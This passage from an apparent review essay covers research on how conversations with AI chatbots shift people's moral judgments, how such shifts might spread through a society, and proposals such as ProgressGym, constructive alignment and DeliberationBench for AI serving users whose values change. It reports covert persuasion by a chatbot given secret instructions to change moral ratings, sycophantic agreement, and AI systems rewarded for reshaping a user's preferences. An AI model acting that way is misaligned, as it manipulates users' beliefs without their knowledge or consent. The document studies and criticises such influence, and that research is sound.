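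A conversation with an AI can also change what people believe about other people's morals. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) compared a modern AI with one whose knowledge stopped in 1930. After people talked with the second AI, the share who thought morality had declined over the past hundred years fell from 61 to 41 per cent, a larger drop than with the modern AI. Such beliefs matter for norms that people follow mainly because they think others do.

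### What lasts, and for whom

The longest follow-up in any of these moral experiments is about two weeks. Studies of other beliefs suggest that the effects of AI conversations can last longer. Landes and colleagues cite work by Costello and colleagues, in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20 per cent. The reduction had not changed significantly two months later. But conspiracy theories involve factual claims, and someone who has learned that a claim is false has a reason not to return to it. There may be no similar reason to keep a changed moral judgment.

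The shift that Rahman and colleagues found disappeared within one task, while those in Hong Kong and in Lyu and colleagues' experiment lasted two weeks. The difference may be due to the questions asked. The two studies with lasting effects asked about the same cases again, so people could stand by a verdict they remembered giving, while Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities after a new dilemma. A conversation might have a lasting effect on someone's view of a particular case but shift their broader values for only a few minutes. However, Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, without AI, whose effect on people's values was still detectable four weeks later, though that exercise targeted values directly.

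Small samples also make the results less certain. With 26 people in the two-way comparison, only a fairly large effect can reach statistical significance, so an estimate that does is likely to be too high. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, especially when they rate an event, discuss it and immediately rate it again. Teng and colleagues reduced the social pressure by using an experimenter who couldn't understand the Chinese conversations. They also infer that participants were unaware of the persuasion, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it likeable and convincing.

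Ratings of this kind are generally a poor guide to how much an AI influences people. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions of the model didn't significantly predict whose judgments shifted. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological. This is the broadest evidence so far that the influence isn't limited to Britain and America. Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes live chats with 447 people in China, but the study measured how much they trusted the AI, not how much it influenced them.

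Experiments give everyone the same conversation, but in ordinary life the influence of AI advice also depends on who asks for it. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans and found that more religious people sought moral advice from chatbots more often, apparently mainly because they seek moral advice from more sources overall. If this holds elsewhere, AI advice may reach traditional communities sooner than their leaders' warnings about it would suggest, but it will compete with clergy, scripture and family.

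### From individual shifts to cultural change

Millions of people can change their minds while their society's average opinion barely moves. Suppose a million people each talk with an AI and shift by about 0.2 standard deviations, in directions independent of one another. Most of these shifts cancel out, so the average typically moves by 0.2 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.0002. If everyone instead shifted by only 0.02 in the same direction, the average would move by the full 0.02, a hundred times as much. Nobody would notice the change in themselves, and an experiment with 200 people would almost certainly miss it.

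On an issue that divides a population evenly, support would change by about 0.8 percentage points if everyone's views shifted by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. If this happened every year and the shifts added up, support would change half as fast as acceptance of homosexuality has risen, which is one of the fastest changes in the surveys.

Whether shifts add up depends on how long they last. If a fraction r of a shift survives until the next conversation, and each conversation adds an amount b, the total approaches:

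b / (1 − r)

In Lyu and colleagues' first experiment, about three quarters of the shift in moral judgments remained after two weeks. If people kept losing a quarter of the remaining shift each fortnight, having an equally effective conversation every fortnight would eventually bring the total close to four times the effect of one conversation. If the conversations then stopped, about 2 per cent of that total would remain after half a year. Two measurements are too few to establish whether the shift fades at a constant rate, and repeated conversations would probably have less and less effect.

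If nothing survives, r is zero and the total never exceeds b. The influence could still matter, because people often consult an assistant when they have to make a decision. A person who briefly cares more about ambition while choosing a job may live with that choice for years.

A shift in opinion can also outlast forgetting if it spreads between people. If a fifth of a town's residents use an assistant and each shifts by 0.02, the town's average moves by 0.004. Suppose conversation between residents then adds 0.002, that change adds another 0.001, and so on. The total shift would reach 0.008, including changes among people who have never used AI. Once most of someone's friends have shifted, those friends may also keep them from returning to their old opinion.

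There is some evidence that an AI's wording carries over into advice its users write for other people. In Rahman and colleagues' study, participants' advice to someone else shared more content words with their own chatbot's messages than with a chatbot's messages to another person about the same dilemma. The difference was 5 to 7 percentage points. Nobody tested whether such advice influences its readers.

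A few widely used models differ most from millions of separate human advisers on the third condition, a common direction. Human advisers, such as a village priest and a city uncle, often disagree, so their errors partly cancel. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all moved people towards personal focus, and the directions of the three shifts were statistically indistinguishable. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral evaluations with survey answers from many countries. The model's answers varied with the language of the question, but this variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries. Its answers matched the survey answers best in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. If users elsewhere move towards the answers they get, their shifts would share a direction.

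Averages don't capture every cultural change, however. The chatbot in Hong Kong raised low ratings and lowered high ones, so the gap between them narrowed from 4.3 to 2.7 points. An AI that did this to a whole population could make people's judgments much more alike without changing the average. Sycophancy could instead make opponents more certain of their views, again without changing the average. It pushes different people's opinions in different directions, but it makes people in general less willing to apologize, because almost everyone who complains about a quarrel is told they were right.

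### A long field experiment

None of these experiments followed people for long enough or looked at their friends. An experiment that could test all three conditions would randomize whole towns as well as individuals. Researchers would offer an assistant to a quarter of the adults in some towns, three quarters in others, and nobody in the rest. Many people in every town would already use AI, so the main comparison would be between two versions of the assistant. One might usually raise obligations to family first and the other personal ambitions, though neither would argue for anything.

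A survey organization with no visible connection to the assistant would interview participants before the experiment and every six months for several years. It would ask the World Values Survey's questions and present moral cases that nobody had discussed with the AI, so participants would be less likely to give the answers they thought researchers wanted or repeat verdicts they remembered. It would also record behaviour, such as donating or helping relatives. In the final year, everyone would use the same version of the assistant.

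If the two groups still differed at the end of that year, the shift would have lasted. If people without the assistant changed more in towns where most of their neighbours had it, the shift would have spread. And if both versions moved people in the same direction compared with the towns that got neither, the assistants would have a common effect in addition to the difference the researchers built in. The towns should be in several countries, preferably including some where values have been moving in opposite directions, as they have in Australia and Pakistan on obedience in children.

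An experiment needs about 39,000 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations. Interviewing people beforehand reduces this to about 14,000 if their first and last answers correlate at 0.8. But many will drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later, of whom 108 had stopped using chatbots. At that rate, each group would have to start with about 38,000 people, and more still because neighbours resemble one another.

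Few universities could pay for this, but AI companies already have the users and regularly change their models' behaviour. Getting consent is harder, because telling participants exactly which values the researchers are watching may change their answers, but participants who aren't told can't fully agree to the risk. Comparing two versions of a model that the public already uses would reduce the problem, since participants would only face influences they might have met anyway.

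## Proposals for AI that serves people whose values are changing

AI companies have to decide how an assistant should treat users whose values are changing, and they can't wait several years for the results of a field experiment. Every available policy carries a risk. An assistant with fixed values may preserve the errors of its time. One built on the medical opinion of 1950 would have told gay users that they were ill, and one built on the values of 2026 may preserve errors that hardly anyone has noticed yet. An assistant that follows its users' values can drop such errors when its users do, but it may also adopt changes that it caused. If an assistant tries to lead users towards better values, its developers need a standard for what is better and the authority to apply it to other people.

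### When a person's earlier and later selves disagree

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the difficulty arises even with a single user whose preferences the AI knows perfectly. In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. As he is now, Bob gives a day without them a score of 10 and a day with them −100. A day of exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives a day with such content 100 and a day without it −100. A day without it turns him back. Over five days, the totals depend on whose scores the AI uses:

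| Whose scores count | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original Bob | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −500 | 500 |
| Bob as he feels on each day | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

An AI serving the original Bob would never show him the content, but one serving the later Bob always would. Scoring each day by how Bob feels on that day also favours converting him, because four days of enthusiasm outweigh one bad day. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks work in much the same way. Standard chatbot training is closer to asking Bob at the end, because raters judge answers after reading them, which can reward flattery.

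Making the AI short-sighted helps only sometimes. If it plans two days ahead, it leaves Bob alone, which scores 20 points against 0 for converting him, but over three days converting him scores 100 against 30. A system that considers only the next click will also favour clickbait, which a system that looked further ahead would avoid because clickbait loses users' trust later.

Most people would probably side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give identical scores to the case of Diana, who is scrolling on her sofa and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana. Because the scores are the same in both cases, a rule based only on them can't protect the original Bob and also let the trainer nudge Diana into exercising.

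Always serving the original self also has problems. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that does this keeps him one. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and found that each either rewarded questionable influence or was too cautious to be practical. Their most cautious rule lets an AI act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing, which rules out any action in both Bob's and Diana's cases.

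Philosophers studied this problem before anyone applied it to AI. L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Having a first child is a standard example. A woman deciding whether to have one can't simply consult her present values, because the experience may change them. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's argument as a reason not to anchor people to their current values, since doing so could keep them from experiences that often change people's values.

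Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and future selves. In a simplified version that weights only the two Bobs, the AI should leave him alone if the original Bob gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight. With the same weights, it would also leave Diana on the sofa. Using different weights for each case would fix this, but choosing them requires judging which change was good. It is also unclear whether a self that will exist only if the AI creates it should get any weight. The adaptive assistant that Tomašev and colleagues propose has a similar problem, because it would have to determine which values would serve its user best.

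### Learning from the history of values

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *ProgressGym* that developers train AI on how human values have developed, so that it could anticipate moral progress instead of preserving present errors. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches, and used it to adapt two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model to each of nine centuries. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of their time. The researchers turned each model's answers to 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews into a profile of 19 numbers.

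An AI system then moves through the centuries, learning from the preferences of each simulated population, and has three tasks:

- **Following:** its values should stay close to those of the current century.
- **Predicting:** its values should come close to those of later centuries.
- **Coevolving:** the simulated people also learn from the AI's answers, and the score depends on how close their own values come to those of later centuries.

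Qiu and colleagues compared methods that retrained the AI on the latest preferences with methods that extended past changes into the future. Neither approach was consistently better. With a training technique called direct preference optimization, retraining did slightly better even at predicting (31.7 against 31.3). With reinforcement learning from human feedback, extending past changes did much better (29.5 against 23.3). In the coevolving task, the best scores were almost equal, at 39.0 for extending past changes and 38.6 for retraining. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

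The simulated people are also weak evidence about real ones. Nearly all the documents are in English, and a modern language model cleaned up the old texts and put them into modern English. Each century's model started from Llama 3, which had been trained on modern writing, so even the thirteenth-century model began with much twenty-first-century knowledge. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models can reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

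Even with perfect historical models, people would still have to decide what counts as progress. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about the direction of moral change, but the predicting and coevolving scores reward closeness to whatever people believed later. A fifteenth-century AI could raise its score by anticipating the abolition of slavery, but also by anticipating the racial doctrines that people used to defend the slave trade before abolition. In Jetter's study of books, language about care and fairness became less common relative to language about loyalty and authority for much of the period after 1800. An AI that extended this trend would have moved away from Singer's expanding moral circle.

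Extending trends also can't produce a moral idea that nobody has had yet. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI could help with moral philosophy instead. They set up a public leaderboard for other researchers' tasks and methods. Tianyi Qiu, who led the project, later led the study of lock-in among users of a shared language model.

### Limits on how far AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran assume that AI will influence what people want whatever its developers intend. Their proposal, constructive alignment, limits how that influence may work without setting a destination for it. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. An assistant should improve its user's well-being, as far as it can estimate it, while respecting five constraints:

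- **Inner coherence:** it should not set these layers against one another, for example by feeding a wish for distraction that undermines a commitment to study.
- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back, the user should not wish that things had gone in some other readily available way.
- **Bounded influence:** the user's preferences should stay within a set distance of where they would have been otherwise, for instance without AI or with a human tutor.
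- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not add to the factual errors on which preferences rest.
- **Empowerment:** the less certain it is about what the user wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bob's case shows why one constraint isn't enough. Once converted, he would endorse his conversion, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it. The rule against adding factual errors would probably stop it, but that rule doesn't cover moral disagreement. Suppose an assistant slowly persuades a woman that she owes her ageing parents nothing. If it has told her nothing false and she endorses her new view, the constraints give no clear reason to object.

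The proposal is a formal sketch without experiments, and some of its details could have odd effects. The limit on influence applies to the distance from the baseline summed over every step. A lasting shift of 0.02 uses up a budget of 1 after 50 steps, while a shift of 0.1 that disappears after five steps uses only half. The formula also compares average outcomes, so an assistant that was equally likely to push someone hard in either direction could pass. Limits on individual users could miss small shifts that add up across a population.

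Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without AI is a poor guide if people's values already involve discrimination or violence. AI may then need to intervene, but deciding when requires a view about which changes are improvements, and their framework doesn't provide one.

### Different norms for different communities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom would eventually agree on a single ethics. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a quilt from many different pieces, rather than seeing some deep truth more clearly. In their view, societies hold together because courts, legislatures and habits of compromise let people live side by side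 without sharing the same values.

Leibo and colleagues propose giving AI assistants more information about the setting they work in and letting communities adapt them to local norms. Assistants would keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over them. A comedy-writing assistant could then make jokes that would be out of place in technical support. More controversially, assistants in a religious school and a secular clinic could give different answers to the same question about contraception.

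The growing differences between countries in the World Values Survey give this approach some support, but some of those differences may be temporary. Permanent disagreement is therefore also an assumption, which Leibo and colleagues adopt because they find it more practical.

People within a community also disagree, and someone has to decide who speaks for them. A gay teenager in a conservative town might get an assistant that the town's elders have adapted to their own norms. Leibo and colleagues would keep some society-wide limits, which might protect him, but people would then argue about what they should be. Separate assistants could drift further apart, as in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues. Mixing all users' feedback would limit the drift, but full mixing would remove the local differences that Leibo and colleagues want to keep.

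Leibo and colleagues reply to the charge of relativism that even if norms vary, researchers can rigorously study which methods of managing conflict work. Their main aim is to keep conflict from tearing a society apart. That is a good aim, but stability can protect injustice. Political compromises in the United States helped preserve slavery for decades, and ending it took a civil war. A standard that gave most weight to avoiding violent conflict would have favoured the compromises.

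### Comparing AI with a deliberative poll

Another approach is to judge how an AI changes people's minds, without first deciding what they should believe. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt propose that AI should influence a user's views much as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens give their opinions on policy proposals, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then give their opinions again.

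*DeliberationBench* uses four American polls with 2,460 participants, held between 2019 and 2023. About half the proposals in the polls concerned how chatbots should behave, and the rest covered voting, energy, taxes and benefits. Other Americans then discussed the same topics with one of six AI models for about ten minutes, while a control group chatted with the models about travel.

On average, people who discussed the topics with AI moved in directions similar to those in the polls. The association was statistically significant for both US political issues (p = 0.02) and the rules about chatbots (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. The six models had similar influence, even though participants liked some much more than others.

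On US political issues, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose by 0.11 after the AI conversations, though the increase was not significantly different from the control group's (p = 0.07). Sycophancy might explain why the AI conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together, but the study did not test this.

Similar average changes also don't show that AI persuaded people by good means. As Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge, a model could move people in the same direction as a poll by using faulty or one-sided arguments. They rightly advise against training models to match the polls, since a model could learn to produce the expected opinions by whatever means worked. They also hope to screen new models with simulated users and recruit people only when the simulation gives a warning. The models that Pohl and colleagues tested were poor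 at imitating how people change their minds, so such a screen could miss real problems.

The standard also depends on which briefing material experts select, and their selection can't be completely neutral. The idea of deliberation among equals comes from Western liberal democracy, and a community that gives more authority to elders or scripture may not accept it as fair. All the data came from the United States and concerned policies rather than general values. Results can go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

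### What would make a change in values an improvement

A moral realist can say that values improve when they get closer to the moral facts. This explains how a whole society can be wrong even if everyone in it is content, but it provides no way to measure the distance. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress in a more measurable way, as doing better at a fixed moral objective with the same resources. But someone has to choose the objective first, so we can't use this definition to judge whether replacing one objective with another is an improvement.

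ProgressGym depends most heavily on this kind of claim, because its scores measure progress only if later values tend to be better. *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives reasons to doubt that they are. People may behave better because wealth and safety have made it easier. Their standards may also have drifted, so the past looks worse only because they judge it by present ones.

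The post contrasts ethics with statistics, where anyone can trace a new test to its inventor and see what difference it made. The moral arguments people cite today closely resemble much older ones, so people may only be using them to justify changes that would have happened anyway. This is a fair challenge to the idea that moral philosophers drive progress, but a weaker one to moral argument theory, because a centuries-old argument can still be new to most of the people who hear it. But if wealth did cause most of the change, an AI trained on old books might learn what people came to believe without learning why.

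Improvement could also mean arriving at values that would survive reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, for example, is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people [they] wished [they] were". Carroll and colleagues point out that no company can collect feedback from people in that condition. Constructive alignment instead relies partly on the judgment of a person's real later self, but the AI has helped to shape that self. Reflection may also lead a person to different values depending on which arguments they hear first, and an assistant could easily influence the order.

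DeliberationBench assumes that a change is legitimate if it comes about by a fair process. Leibo and colleagues assume something similar when they trust institutions whose decisions even the losing side accepts. This standard is useful in practice because people who disagree about abortion may still agree on rules for discussing it. But it doesn't avoid the moral dispute entirely. Suppose Virginia had held a deliberative poll on slavery in 1800, with a random sample of its voters. The poll would have been unfair because it excluded enslaved people, but the organizers could have seen this only if they already accepted that enslaved people had an equal claim to be heard. Anyone who thinks animals' interests count can raise a similar objection to polls today.

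A fair process could also reach a terrible conclusion. If a perfectly run poll favoured torturing prisoners, a realist could say the participants were mistaken, just as a well-run experiment can give a misleading result. Someone who thinks fairness alone makes a conclusion right would have to accept the verdict or find a flaw in the procedure. Most people would probably reject the verdict before finding any flaw, which suggests that they don't judge moral change by its process alone.

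Fairness is more useful for deciding which kinds of influence to forbid. A realist can object to hidden persuasion because it works as well for false moral claims as for true ones. Someone who values reflection can object that it bypasses a person's judgment, and a defender of fair process can object that nobody gets a chance to answer it. Their support for the same ban would resemble Rawls's overlapping consensus. The ban would cover the chatbot in Hong Kong that had secret instructions to change people's moral ratings, but it wouldn't settle what an assistant should tell a user who openly asks for its view on euthanasia.

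It also would not settle what to do if fair processes in different countries led to opposite results. If deliberative polls supported obedience in children in Pakistan and rejected it in Australia, Leibo and colleagues could let assistants in the two countries give different advice. A realist might suspect that at least one of the polls was wrong. A company that offered the same model in both countries would still have to decide whether to give parents the same advice.
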